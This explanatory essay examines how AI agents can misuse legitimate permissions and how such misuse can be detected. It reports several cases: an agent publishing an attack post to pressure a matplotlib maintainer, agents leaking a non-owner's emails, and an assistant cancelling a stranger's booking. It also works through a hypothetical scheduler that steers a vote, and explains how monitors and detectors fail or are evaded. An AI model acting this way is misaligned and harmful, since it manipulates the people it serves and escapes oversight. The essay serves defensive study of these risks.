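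A single request can set many details of a meeting. Google's *Events*, a reference page for developers, lists only the start and end times as required, but the same request can also name the guests, mark some of them as optional, add a description and attachments, set up to five reminders, and choose whether guests get an email about the event.

The standard advice is to give a program only the access its task requires. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder called this rule "least privilege" in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) and argued that it limits the damage from accidents and errors. Google advises developers to choose the narrowest scope they can. Yet its guide to creating events has them request the broadest calendar scope, which includes permanently deleting calendars, although Google lists three narrower scopes that would be enough.

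A narrower scope would prevent a faulty assistant from deleting a whole calendar. But least privilege limits only the kinds of actions a program can take, not how often it takes them or for what purpose. A scheduling assistant must be able to invite people to meetings, so even the narrowest scope that lets it work also lets it invite anyone, any number of times.

### A hypothetical assistant for 1,000 staff

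Suppose a company gives its 1,000 employees an AI assistant that arranges their meetings. Each employee has let it manage their calendar events and send email on their behalf. It can also read meeting transcripts to write summaries. The example is hypothetical, but the calendar and mail permission scopes are real.

| What the assistant sets | Permission it uses | What it could do with this alone |
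|---|---|---|
| Meeting time | Managing calendar events | Pick an hour when certain people are busy |
| Invitees | Managing calendar events | Leave someone out, or mark them as optional |
| Agenda order | Managing calendar events (the agenda goes in the description) | Put an item last, when little time remains |
| Reminders | Managing calendar events, on each employee's own calendar | Remind some people and not others |
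| Summary | Reading transcripts and sending email | Record a tentative view as a decision |

One scope covers the first four rows, so an employee can't let the assistant set reminders without also letting it choose invitees. An ordinary organiser couldn't set other people's reminders, because those belong to each person's own copy of the event. This assistant can, because it holds tokens that each give access to one employee's account and together cover the whole company.

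Suppose eleven managers have to choose between supplier A and supplier B. Six prefer B and five prefer A, and the assistant's choices lean towards A. The cause could be a deal between A and the assistant's developer, or a slight unintended bias in the model. Each manager has a 90 per cent chance of attending, independently of the others, and whoever attends votes for their preferred supplier. With a neutral meeting time, B wins about 68 per cent of the time, A wins about 7 per cent, and the remaining votes are ties.

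If the assistant picks an hour that cuts the chance of attending to 60 per cent for each of two of B's supporters, B's chance of winning falls to 43 per cent and A's rises to 23. If it also leaves a third supporter of B off the invitation, B's chance falls to 15 per cent and A's rises to 54. These two choices make A the likely winner without changing anyone's opinion or exceeding the assistant's permissions. If the vote is tied, the assistant can describe A as the provisional choice in the summary and leave the question until the last five minutes of the next meeting's agenda.

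The evidence for these links is uneven. Absent managers certainly can't vote if the company doesn't allow proxies. But the fall from 90 to 60 per cent is invented, and a manager with a scheduling conflict can ask to move the meeting. People tend to keep defaults, but most of the evidence comes from choices that don't require attendance, such as electricity tariffs.

There is some evidence that agendas affect what groups decide. In *Agenda Influence and Its Implications* (1977), Michael Levine and Charles Plott describe designing the sequence of votes by which a flying club chose its new planes. The club ended up with the kind of fleet Levine and Plott wanted. But they controlled which options the members voted on at each stage, which is a stronger influence than ordering unrelated items on a list.

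Selective reminders would hardly matter in a meeting this small. If reminders to A's five supporters had the 1.4-percentage-point effect of the average government nudge, they would bring in about one extra person every fourteen meetings. The evidence on summaries is indirect. Biased writing suggestions shifted writers' views in experiments, but reading someone else's summary is a different task, and those experiments didn't test whether a biased summary changes what a committee does next.

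The combined effect of all five is the least supported part of the argument. Their effects can't simply be added, because the agenda doesn't affect someone who missed the meeting. If the manager left off the invitation complains, the company might also check the assistant's other choices.

Choosing a supplier is a single decision that the managers can reverse. The same permissions would give the assistant something closer to lasting control if the managers were deciding whether to replace it, because it would arrange the meetings where they discussed that decision.

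### When the wrong person gives the instructions

An assistant with well-chosen permissions can still use them on behalf of someone who lacks them. Norm Hardy, a programmer, described this problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988) using the example of a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could choose where it saved its debugging output. One user entered the name of a billing file in that directory, and the compiler overwrote the file. The user had no right to change it, but the operating system checked only the compiler's rights.

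AI agents are prone to the same mistake because they take instructions in ordinary language from many people. For *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make agents misbehave. The agents had email accounts, long-term memory and access to the chat service Discord. One researcher complained about a lost email to Ash, an agent that belonged to someone else, and said that time was running out. Ash gave the researcher the sender, subject and identification number of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to the complaint. When the researcher asked for the contents too, Ash handed over nine unrelated messages. Every request Ash made to its mail service was valid because Ash had permission to read that mailbox.

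When a researcher asked another agent to arrange a meeting with its owner, the agent treated the request as suspicious and refused, but it disclosed the owner's private email address in the same exchange.

The researchers set out to find weaknesses, so, as they acknowledge, these cases show that such failures happen but not how often. They also placed no restrictions on the agents' tools, and a company's scheduling assistant would probably have tighter limits.

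In 2025, researchers showed that a calendar invitation from a stranger could make an assistant use its own permissions. They reported this to Google, which introduced specific protections. The researchers judged that the risk could fall from high or critical to medium or lower.

Hardy's remedy was to tie the authority to the request. The compiler would have used its own permission to write the statistics but the user's permission to write the debugging output, and the attempt to overwrite the billing file would have failed. If Ash worked this way, a request from the researcher could reach only the emails the researcher had a right to see. The remedy wouldn't help with the 1,000-employee assistant, whose instructions come from people entitled to give them.

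Sometimes the permission check is missing. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* describes an Australian man who asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a sold-out fitness class. The assistant discovered that the booking system let users cancel each other's reservations, and it removed a stranger from the list. It had earlier used another flaw to book classes for him months beyond the normal limit.

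Axios calls this Australia's first known autonomous AI hack. The cancellation changed one small decision, who got a place. It is the easiest failure here to fix, because a booking system that checked whether the reservation belonged to the user would have refused the request. A dispute over computer code earlier in the year did not involve a missing check of this kind.

### The matplotlib dispute

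In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun tried to contribute to matplotlib, a widely used charting library that volunteers maintain on the code-sharing site GitHub. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to tools, memory and messaging. The agent proposed replacing a slow function in three files. According to its log, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), the change cut the operation's time in tests by 36 per cent, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds.

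Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, rejected the change because the task was for human contributors. In a series of posts, he explained that Matplotlib requires a person to take part in new contributions, to limit the work for its volunteers. He wrote in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the maintainers had also set this task aside for beginners, and that he had spent longer describing it than it would have taken him to make the change himself. He thought this effort was wasted on an agent because helping a beginner through a first contribution may bring the project a new volunteer.

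The agent then searched Shambaugh's past contributions and found that he had made similar speed improvements himself. It wrote a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of hypocrisy and prejudice, published it on its blog, and linked to it in a comment on the rejected change. In the comment, it wrote, "Judge the code, not the coder" (quoted in Willison, 2026). It listed "Research is weaponizable" among the lessons in its log. Its next steps included watching for Shambaugh's response and perhaps appealing to the other maintainers.

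The agent soon published an apology, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned*. It admitted that its response had been "personal and unfair" and wrote that maintainers have good reasons to set limits on contributions. But it left the original attack online and kept submitting code to other projects.

The agent needed only an ordinary GitHub account to do all of this. Anyone with an account can read a contributor's public history, propose a change, comment on it and publish a blog there. The agent never had the more powerful permission to accept code into matplotlib, so least privilege worked as intended, but the agent put pressure on a person who did have that permission. Shambaugh called this an "autonomous influence operation against a supply chain gatekeeper".

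The agent's operator came forward anonymously about a week later and described the project as a social experiment. The operator said the agent ran on an isolated machine with its own accounts, and had instructions to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work. They had also switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. According to Shambaugh, when the agent told them about comments on its work, they usually replied something like "you respond, dont ask me". After the agent reported the angry reaction, they told it to act more professionally.

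The operator also published the file that defined the agent's personality. It included an instruction to have strong opinions and the line "Don't stand down", but also an instruction not to be an asshole. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was, since it contained none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safeguards. The agent could edit the file, and the operator did not know when some of the more combative lines had appeared.

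It is uncertain whether the agent acted alone. Shambaugh estimated a 75 per cent chance that it wrote the attack without the operator's direction, a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5 per cent chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. His main evidence is the agent's GitHub activity, which he found continued day and night for 59 hours. The attack appeared eight hours into that period.

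That makes it very unlikely that a person did everything by hand, but a person could have sent one instruction during those hours without leaving a trace on GitHub. Willison thought an OpenClaw agent might well do this on its own but noted that prompting one to do it would also be trivial. Experience with similar agents fits either account. Shapira and colleagues found that their own OpenClaw agents rarely worked independently unless someone explicitly told them how, but Rathbun's operator had told it to schedule its own tasks.

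The attack did not change the decision. The maintainers later concluded that the speed gain was too fragile and varied too much between machines to be worth having, so they would not have accepted the code from anyone. The agent's account became inactive after Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down.

The effect on his reputation is harder to judge. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked directly to its blog. His estimate is rough and covers only people who chose to comment, some of whom probably favoured AI contributions before they read the post. The news site Ars Technica also covered the dispute, using quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up, and later withdrew the article.

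Shambaugh was unusually well placed to respond because he recognised the author as an AI agent, understood how such software worked and had time to write his own account the same day. He worries about people who have none of these advantages, and about one operator running a hundred such agents. That campaign would be much larger than this one but would need no new permission. Groups of agents have already bothered maintainers. According to Willison, the AI Village project's agents sent prominent open-source developers time-wasting "acts of kindness" in December 2025.

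### Narrower scopes and human approval

A company could let its scheduling assistant only see when people are free and suggest times, while an employee sends the invitation. Google already offers a scope for this. The assistant could then no longer leave people out or remind them selectively. But it could still suggest an hour that suits one side, and the company would lose much of the convenience it bought the assistant for. Google offers no scope that would let an assistant change a meeting's time but not its guests, or invite at most ten people a day. An application could impose such limits on itself, but the user would have to trust its developer to do so.

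Narrower scopes would have helped even less in the matplotlib case. An agent that couldn't comment or publish would have been harmless, but it also couldn't have proposed code.

Human approval looks more promising, because a person can judge purpose and tone. If Rathbun's operator had read the post before the agent published it, the attack might never have appeared. The operator could have done so but told the agent not to ask. This is an extreme form of approval fatigue, in which people who face many requests stop examining them. Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues found in *Android Permissions* (2012) that only 17 per cent of the people they studied paid attention to permissions when installing a phone app. Few participants had any reason to expect trouble, and someone approving their fortieth meeting of the week has little reason to either.

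Suppose the 1,000 employees hold 400 meetings a day, and the assistant makes five choices for each meeting. If every choice needed approval, there would be 2,000 approvals a day. One reviewer who spent 15 seconds on each would need more than eight hours and would surely stop reading carefully long before the end. Dividing the work among the staff would leave each person a manageable two approvals a day, but nobody would see enough meetings to notice that supplier A's opponents kept being busy.

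Approval may also come from the wrong person. In another case Shapira and colleagues describe, a researcher asked Ash to keep a secret and then to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email, so it proposed resetting its whole email setup. It asked for confirmation twice, both times from the researcher rather than its owner. It then disabled its own access to email, but the secret message was still on the mail provider's server.

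In the gym example, the man who wanted the place would have been the natural person to approve the cancellation, and the stranger who lost it would have had no say. The same problem arises whenever an operator runs agents to influence other people. Asking the operator to approve each message doesn't protect the recipients, though it may slow the operator down.

### A second model as a checker

A company can have a second AI model approve or block each action the first one takes. The second model can read 2,000 requests a day at little cost, without the lapses that boredom causes in human reviewers. It would be most useful where the harm is visible in a single action. For example, a model assigned only to look for personal attacks would probably have flagged a 1,100-word rant about a named volunteer.

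A checker that judges each request by its appearance can approve a harmless-looking request that exposes private data. Shapira and colleagues demonstrated this weakness with an agent called Jarvis, whose owner's mailbox contained an email with a social security number, a bank account number and medical details. When someone other than the owner asked for the social security number in the email, Jarvis refused. When that person asked for the whole email, Jarvis sent it with nothing removed. This isn't a direct test, because Jarvis was the agent itself and not a separate checker, but a checker built from a similar model could easily make the same mistake.

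The acts in the calendar example are harder still, because each has a good explanation. Two o'clock on Tuesday may really be the first hour when most people are free, and a checker that saw only this request would be right to approve it. A checker that blocked anything slightly doubtful would create its own approval fatigue, since a false alarm on 1 per cent of requests would send 20 a day back to a person. If the same model is used for both the assistant and the checker, and the assistant's tilt towards supplier A comes from that model, the checker will probably share the tilt and rate the choice as sensible.

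### Rules that depend on earlier acts

*A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (Clark and Wilson, 1987) drew on the accounting practice of separation of duty, which limits the steps that one person can combine. For example, the employee who orders goods should not also confirm their arrival and approve the payment. Each step is legitimate on its own, but someone who did all three could pay for goods that never came.

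For the scheduling assistant, this could mean that whoever chooses the time of a meeting is not allowed to choose the guests or write the summary. In the supplier example, B would have a 43 per cent chance of winning if the assistant controlled only the time, compared with 15 per cent if it also chose the guests. B would still be much worse off than with a neutral time.

Separating duties only works, however, if the parties are independent. In an office, two employees would have to agree to commit a fraud, and either might refuse or report the other. Two copies of one model can share a bias without coordinating, so the company would have to give some of the choices to a person, or to a system that someone else built and that wouldn't be expected to have the same bias.

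In the Chinese Wall model, which David Brewer and Michael Nash published in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989), a user's permissions depend on which files the user has already opened. They designed it for financial advisers who work for competing clients. An adviser can at first open any bank's files. Once the adviser has opened Bank A's files, the system refuses access to Bank B's but still allows access to an oil company's, because the oil company doesn't compete with Bank A.

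A calendar service could apply the same idea to decisions. The assistant could set either the time or the guest list for the supplier meeting, but not both. The service would need a record of which acts belong together, which is harder to compile for meetings than for banks. A list of competing banks rarely changes, whereas the choice of a supplier may involve three meetings, a dozen emails and a shared document, with no labels linking them. An employee could add labels, but so could the assistant, and it could label items wrongly.

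Rules based on history also need a reliable record of who did what. Rathbun published under one name, so anyone could link its proposal, research and attack. If the operator had used a separate account for each, every account would have had a short and fairly harmless history. A history-based rule would have caught the combination only if GitHub could tell that one operator ran all the accounts.

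## Detecting patterns across accounts and conversations

People who run campaigns on social media hide which accounts are theirs by giving each one its own name, photograph and history. Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues (2025) explain in *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* that an account in a campaign may look ordinary until someone compares it with the others. Platforms therefore need aggregate monitoring, which means watching for patterns across many acts, accounts or conversations instead of judging each one alone.

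### From shared habits to clusters of accounts

Most methods for finding coordinated accounts follow roughly the four steps in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (2020):

1. Choose a trace, meaning a behaviour that one operator's accounts might share, such as posting the same links.
2. Connect each account to every link it posted.
3. Connect the accounts to one another, more strongly the more their links overlap.
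4. Look for clusters of accounts with unusually strong connections.

Accounts sharing the same link is better evidence of coordination when the link is rare. In *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026) therefore give each link a weight of ln(1 + N/n), where N is the number of accounts and n is the number that posted the link. Among 10,000 accounts, a newspaper article that 5,000 posted gets a weight of 1.1, while a page on an obscure site that five posted gets 7.6.

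The same steps work for hashtags, reposts and wording. Timing can be a trace too. *Beyond Interaction Patterns* (2025) looks for accounts that repeatedly repost the same sources within ten seconds. Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues give two matching acts less weight the further apart they are in time, rather than using a fixed cut-off.

Images and infrastructure can also connect accounts. In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, Yang and Menczer (2023) describe 1,140 Twitter accounts that apparently used ChatGPT to write posts, many of them about cryptocurrency. The accounts promoted three supposed news sites, whose operator had registered the domains within two days of each other and hosted them at the same IP address. Many accounts also posted selfies stolen from other sites. Each account followed an average of about 13 others in the network, and the numbers varied much less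 than they do among real users. Having a model reword a post takes an operator almost no work, but setting up new domains, servers and networks of followers takes more.

### How well the methods work

Twitter used to publish the posts of accounts it had removed for taking part in influence operations, which researchers could use to test their detection methods. In *Unmasking the Web of Deceit* (2023), Luceri, Pantè and colleagues compared removed accounts from six countries' operations with ordinary users who had posted about the same topics.

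They first tried the thresholds that earlier researchers had used to decide when two accounts were suspiciously similar. They measured the results by AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random fake account as more suspicious than a random real one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and the old thresholds gave 0.47 to 0.61. Adjusting the thresholds to fit the data raised the range to 0.52 to 0.72.

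Two changes by Luceri and colleagues helped more. They looked for accounts that were at least somewhat similar to many others, rather than very similar to one, and they combined five traces in one network. These changes raised the average AUC to 0.83. Combining traces helped because operations behaved differently. Rapid reposting connected 71 per cent of the fake accounts in the Cuban operation but only 11 per cent of those from Egypt and the United Arab Emirates. With all five traces, the network included 84 to 97 per cent of each country's fake accounts.

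Finally, they trained a classifier on accounts that Twitter had already labelled. Of the accounts it flagged, 95 per cent were fake (its precision), and it flagged 70 per cent of all the fake accounts (its recall).

These are good results, but the test was easier than the real task. Twitter had already caught the fake accounts, using methods it didn't disclose, so the test measures how well a detector finds accounts like those. The researchers also had the complete posting history of each fake account but at most 100 tweets from each ordinary user, which may have made the two groups easier to tell apart. The operations had all ended by 2020, before operators could use ChatGPT.

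Results also varied widely between operations in later tests. Silva and colleagues combined three traces across nine operations, and their best method had an average AUC of about 0.75. It ranked the accounts in a Venezuelan operation almost perfectly, but its AUC for one Iranian operation was 0.34, which is worse than random ranking. The method couldn't score about half of the fake accounts in the nine datasets because they had too little relevant activity.

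Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, tested detectors on 26 operations. Their best detector used the timing of reposts and had a median F1 score of 0.62, compared with 0.39 for the best earlier method. F1 combines precision and recall into a score with a maximum of 1. The comparison isn't quite fair, because they gave their detector the number of fake accounts to find, though the scoring of the earlier methods also made some use of the correct answers.

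Their more important finding is that a tight cluster of similar accounts is not good evidence of an influence operation. They found a cluster denser than chance would predict in almost every dataset, even when it had little to do with the known operation. A network diagram showing a dense cluster can therefore look more convincing than it should.

Whether a similarity between accounts is suspicious depends on how likely it is to occur by chance. In an example Silva and colleagues give from the Cuban data, two pairs of accounts had almost the same hashtag similarity, about 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the less active pair, a similarity that high would occur by chance less than 1 per cent of the time. The other pair posted so much that chance alone would usually have made them even more similar. Comparison with ordinary users can also overturn a finding. Earlier studies had suggested that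 several states were coordinating their operations with one another, but according to Iannucci and colleagues, *Beyond Interaction Patterns* found no statistical evidence of this once it included ordinary accounts.

### When every message is worded differently

Many coordinated accounts are still easy to detect. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026) identified 734,173 coordinated Chinese-language accounts on X between May 2024 and March 2026 just by looking for identical or nearly identical posts. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) found coordinated accounts that relied on copied text and concentrated reposting. But these studies could find only the operators who copied, and language models make copying unnecessary.

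In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested what happens when operators stop posting copies of the same message. They collected about a million messages from 195 public Telegram channels, mostly focused on geopolitics and the wars in the Middle East, and inserted their own AI-written campaigns so that they knew exactly which messages a detector should find. Detectors that looked for identical text, shared links or synchronised posting failed once the campaigns reworded their messages, left out links or spread out their posts. A detector that compared the meaning of messages across languages could still find loud campaigns, even when their messages were translated, but it missed quiet ones. Its false alarms also fell more heavily on some political perspectives than on others.

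Antonakaki and Ioannidis repeated the test in a simulated version of Telegram, where all the detectors failed. Messages in the simulated channels were about 40 times more alike in meaning than real ones, so the campaigns didn't stand out. A detector's score in a simulation like *IO Factory* may therefore poorly predict its performance on a real platform.

Tools that judge one account at a time have even more trouble with AI-written posts. Botometer, a widely used program, scores Twitter accounts from 0 to 5 on how much they resemble bots, using more than 1,000 features of their profiles, posts and contacts. Yang and Menczer ran it on the 1,140 AI accounts with a cut-off of 2.5, and it flagged almost none of them as bots. They expected this, because Botometer's developers had trained it before ChatGPT's release and the accounts posted a humanlike mix of original tweets, replies and reposts.

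The researchers had found the network because its operator was careless. They searched Twitter for "as an ai language model", a phrase ChatGPT often used when it refused a request. Most people who posted the phrase were probably discussing ChatGPT, but some accounts had posted refusals by accident, and several of those accounts linked to the same three websites. An operator can remove such phrases with a simple filter. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a scam network that asked ChatGPT to leave out em dashes, which many people saw as a sign of AI writing.

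### Why a good detector flags mostly real people

Yang and Menczer also tried programs that estimate whether AI wrote a text. GPTZero gave almost every post a score near zero. OpenAI's detector did better. When they averaged its scores over each account's tweets, it separated the 1,140 AI accounts from 1,140 human ones with an F1 score of 0.84.

Yang and Menczer then applied the same cut-off to 1,986 random Twitter accounts, and the detector flagged 815. They checked the 250 with the highest scores by hand and found only a few that looked suspicious. Many of the others had posted just one or two very short tweets, and the detector gave high scores even to "thank you" and "amen".

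Short tweets were part of the problem, but the base rate (the share of all cases that a detector should flag) also mattered. Half of the accounts in the test were AI-run, whereas Yang and Menczer believed such accounts were still rare on Twitter.

Suppose a platform has 1 million accounts and 1,000 of them are fake. A detector catches 90 per cent of the fakes and wrongly flags 1 per cent of real users.

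| | Test with equal numbers | Whole platform |
|---|---|---|
| Fake accounts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Real accounts | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Fake accounts flagged | 900 | 900 |
| Real accounts flagged | 10 | 9,990 |
| Share of flagged accounts that are fake | 99% | 8% |

The detector is equally good in both columns, but the platform has so many real users that 1 per cent of them far outnumber the fakes. For half of the flagged accounts to be fake, the detector could wrongly flag only about 0.09 per cent of real users.

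The same arithmetic applies to the classifier that Luceri and colleagues trained. About 6 per cent of the accounts in their data were fake. If the classifier judged every account, its precision and recall imply that it wrongly flagged about 0.2 per cent of real users. On the platform with 1 million accounts, the same error rates would lead it to flag 700 fakes and about 2,200 real users, and its precision would fall from 95 per cent to about 24 per cent.

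A platform that automatically suspended every account in the last column would suspend 11 real users for each fake. But the detector could still save staff much work, because they would have to examine about 12 flagged accounts to find one fake, compared with 1,000 accounts chosen at random.

### Adding up weak signals

Combining several weak signals can help with a low base rate. In the example, the odds that a random account is fake are 1 to 999. If fake accounts are twice as likely as real ones to have some feature, such as a stolen profile photograph, finding that feature doubles the odds. With ten such features that occur independently of one another, the odds become:

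(1 ÷ 999) × 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ÷ 999 ≈ 1.03

An account with all ten features is therefore about as likely to be fake as real, though no single feature would justify more than mild suspicion.

However, few accounts may have all ten features. If each feature occurs in 60 per cent of fake accounts and 30 per cent of real ones, only about 6 of the 1,000 fake accounts will have all ten, as will about 6 of the 999,000 real ones. The platform could also flag accounts with eight of the ten, but the two missing features are evidence that the account is real, so the odds that such an account is fake are only about 1 to 12.

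The calculation also assumes that the features are independent, and on social media they rarely are. During a football match, a fan may use the same hashtags, post the same links and repost the same official account as thousands of other fans, all within a few minutes. These four apparent signals of coordination all have the same cause, the match. If ten signals are worth only three independent ones, the odds rise to 8 to 999 instead of 1,024 to 999, and the account is almost certainly real. Silva and colleagues multiply their signals together and caution that the result isn't a true probability because the signals aren't independent. Their method adjusts for how active each account is and how popular each item is, but not for interests that two users share.

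Iannucci and colleagues calculated how much pooling should help in theory. If an operation's accounts all coordinate in M independent and equally revealing ways, pooling should make the operation detectable even when each signal is weaker by a factor of √M than it would need to be on its own. With seven kinds of behaviour, each signal could be only 38 per cent as strong.

Pooling helped less in the 26 real operations. Pairs of accounts that overlapped typically did so in only one or two of the seven ways, and different parts of an operation did different things, so averaging the signals diluted the strongest one. An operation was easy to detect from the pooled signals only if at least one kind of behaviour already made it easy to detect.

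This seems to contradict Luceri and colleagues, who got more consistent results by combining traces. They connected two accounts if they shared any of the five traces, so a missing trace couldn't weaken a connection. That approach is better suited to finding accounts with different habits, but it is also more likely to connect ordinary users by chance.

AI companies can also pool signals across their users' accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested this on simulated traffic in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*. Pooling signals caught misuse split across accounts about 30 per cent earlier than judging each conversation alone, but the advantage shrank as ordinary traffic grew.

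### How AI companies look across conversations

An AI company can see part of a campaign before anyone posts it, but what it sees is often ambiguous. OpenAI writes that much of the activity it investigates falls into a "gray zone" of requests that could be innocent or abusive depending on context, such as translating a text, modifying code or creating a website. Checking each request on its own can't settle which it is, so OpenAI concentrates on patterns of behaviour over time.

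People can't read millions of conversations a day to find such patterns, and most users wouldn't want them to. Anthropic has described two systems in which AI models read the conversations and write summaries for its staff. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first, which looks for similar conversations across many users. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) described the second, which usually looks at many interactions by one user. Anthropic developed this second system when it released a version of its model Claude that could operate a computer by itself.

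| System | Step | What the output keeps | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clio | Summarise each conversation | The topic or task, the language, the number of turns | The exact wording and, if the model follows its instructions, private details |
| Clio | Group similar summaries | Which conversations resemble one another | Groups with too few accounts or conversations |
| Clio | Describe each group | A title and a short summary | Private details and most differences within the group |
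| Clio | Check the descriptions | Groups whose descriptions pass | Groups whose descriptions still contain private details |
| Hierarchical summaries | Summarise each interaction | The user's apparent aim, any real-world results, the language | Most of the text and images |
| Hierarchical summaries | Summarise a user's summaries together | Types of use, possible harms, references to typical examples | Most individual events |
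| Hierarchical summaries | Assign a level of harm | A ranking of which users a person should review | The reasons, which remain in the report |

Clio also arranges its groups into broader categories, so an analyst can start with "writing" and work down to a topic as narrow as formulaic text for search engines. Because the models compare summaries by meaning rather than wording, Clio can group requests that an operator has phrased differently.

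Clio found a cluster in which many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were automated and working together to produce spam, and banned them. Checking each conversation separately would have missed this abuse, because no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules.

Anthropic also needs the second system to catch abuse such as click farms, which use fake clicks to defraud advertisers. Someone who asks Claude to click a button may be testing a website, so the summary of any one interaction would look harmless. A model that reads several hundred summaries together can detect that the user does nothing but click on advertisements. Its report cites particular interactions, and a reviewer who suspects a violation reads those along with a random sample of others.

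Both systems did well in Anthropic's own tests. Clio put 94 per cent of about 19,500 artificial conversations into the right broad category, and a run on 100,000 conversations cost an estimated $49. For the second system, human raters judged 96 per cent of the summaries of single interactions accurate enough to determine whether harm had occurred, and 98 per cent complete enough. If a user had 500 interactions, about 20 summaries would be inaccurate, but a pattern across most of the 500 would still be visible. Sumers and colleagues found the reports on whole users harder to evaluate because these reports involve more interpretation. Their reviewers considered them highly reliable, but the researchers didn't publish a figure.

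A model can also flag harms that it wasn't instructed to look for, as the second system did with attempts to buy ingredients for explosives. Excluding deliberate tests of the system, the worst behaviour it had found by February 2025 was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. That is weak evidence about what people do with agents now, because Claude's ability to operate a computer was new and fairly limited at the time.

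Both systems can miss some campaigns. If an operator made only a few requests from each of a thousand accounts, a report on any one user would show little. Clio could still group those requests if they were about the same subject, but not if they were varied enough to blend into ordinary use. Clio also can't find rare events, however serious, because it looks for patterns that many conversations share. Tamkin and colleagues warn that abuse may have taken place even when Clio finds no suspicious group, and that Clio can't determine a user's intentions or observe what happens after a conversation.

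### Campaigns that leave the platform

An operator can avoid these systems by downloading an open model. Yang and Menczer predicted this in 2023, and the operators of the Iranian and Chinese campaigns later did it. Social media platforms could still look for the resulting accounts, but no AI company would have logs to search.

Other operators spread their work across several companies' models, as MJ Rathbun's operator did. OpenAI banned an influence operation, probably Russian, that used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other companies' models. OpenAI linked another operation it had banned to one Anthropic later caught, but only because Anthropic had published details of its case. Anthropic also shares some of its findings with authorities and other companies in the industry.

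Social media companies have the same difficulty. *Uncovering Coordinated Cross-Platform Information Operations* (2024) traced a network that promoted the Republican presidential candidate on X, YouTube and outside websites before the 2024 US election. The study started with suspiciously similar accounts on X and followed their links. YouTube would have had much less evidence if it had looked only at its own videos, and an operator who never linked one platform to another would have been harder to trace.

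### Real movements and private conversations

People who join a protest or petition coordinate openly. They use the same hashtag, post at an agreed time and copy wording from an organiser, as the Los Angeles apartment owners and Sierra Club members did when they wrote to the air regulator. People can also act alike without a plan. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) notes that memes and viral trends can align thousands of people through emotion or shared identity.

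Coordination detectors measure how similar accounts are, not whether they are deceptive. Stolen photographs and a server no one else uses, when shared by a group of accounts, are better evidence of a single operator than a shared opinion is. Even a shared IP address can mislead, because everyone in an office or student residence may use the same one. The risk to real movements is greatest when a platform acts on similarity alone, especially if false alarms are more common for some political views than for others, as they were in the Telegram test.

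A company has to know more about its users to gather better evidence. Tamkin and colleagues designed Clio to keep most of that information from Anthropic's staff, and when they audited a run on 5,000 conversations, they found no private details in the final groups. They don't offer a mathematical guarantee of privacy, and they acknowledge that their safeguards could fail together and that a summary could reveal something sensitive about a whole community. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines whether someone could extract private information from such summaries.

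Anthropic removes some of these protections when it uses Clio to look for abuse. It turns off the minimum group size, which would otherwise hide an operator with a handful of accounts, and skips the final check for private details. It can also link the results to individual accounts. Only a few authorised staff can see the results, and Anthropic doesn't ban anyone automatically because of a Clio group. These restrictions limit who can misuse the information, but users have to trust the company to follow them.

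Anthropic has agreed not to retain some trusted organisations' data, and it excludes them from Clio. This protects their privacy but limits what the company can detect. Following one operator from ChatGPT to Claude to X would reduce privacy further, because the three companies would have to compare details of suspicious accounts. With a base rate of one in a thousand, most of those accounts could easily belong to people who had done nothing wrong.

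## Rules that count small acts together and tests that measure their effect

A platform that discovers that one operator runs 1,000 accounts knows which accounts are acting together, but not whether they changed what anyone thinks or does. Detection also doesn't settle how to treat acts that are each allowed on their own. Lawmakers in banking and finance faced that problem decades before AI agents existed, and their solutions have been in use long enough for problems to appear. Finding out whether the accounts changed anyone's views or behavior takes an experiment.

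### Cash deposits of more than $10,000 a day

US banks must tell the Treasury when someone deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day, so that investigators can follow money from crime. People could avoid this by splitting a large deposit into small ones, so in 1987 the Treasury required banks to add related transactions together, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a study by GAO, Congress's auditors.

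The regulation, eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, requires a bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and that the cash going in, or the cash going out, totals more than $10,000 in one business day. Transactions at all the bank's US branches count together. If someone deposits $4,000 in cash at each of three branches on a Monday, and the bank knows this, it must treat the deposits as a single deposit of $12,000 and report it.

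Someone who deposits $9,500 on Monday and $9,500 on Tuesday stays below the threshold on both days. To cover cases that the daily count misses, Congress made it a crime to split transactions to evade the report. The statute, govinfo's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, sets a maximum sentence of five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases. Prosecutors must prove that the person intended to evade the report, but since 1994 they have not had to prove that the person acted "willfully", according to the Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual 2033 Structuring*. Banks must also report deposits that look like splitting.

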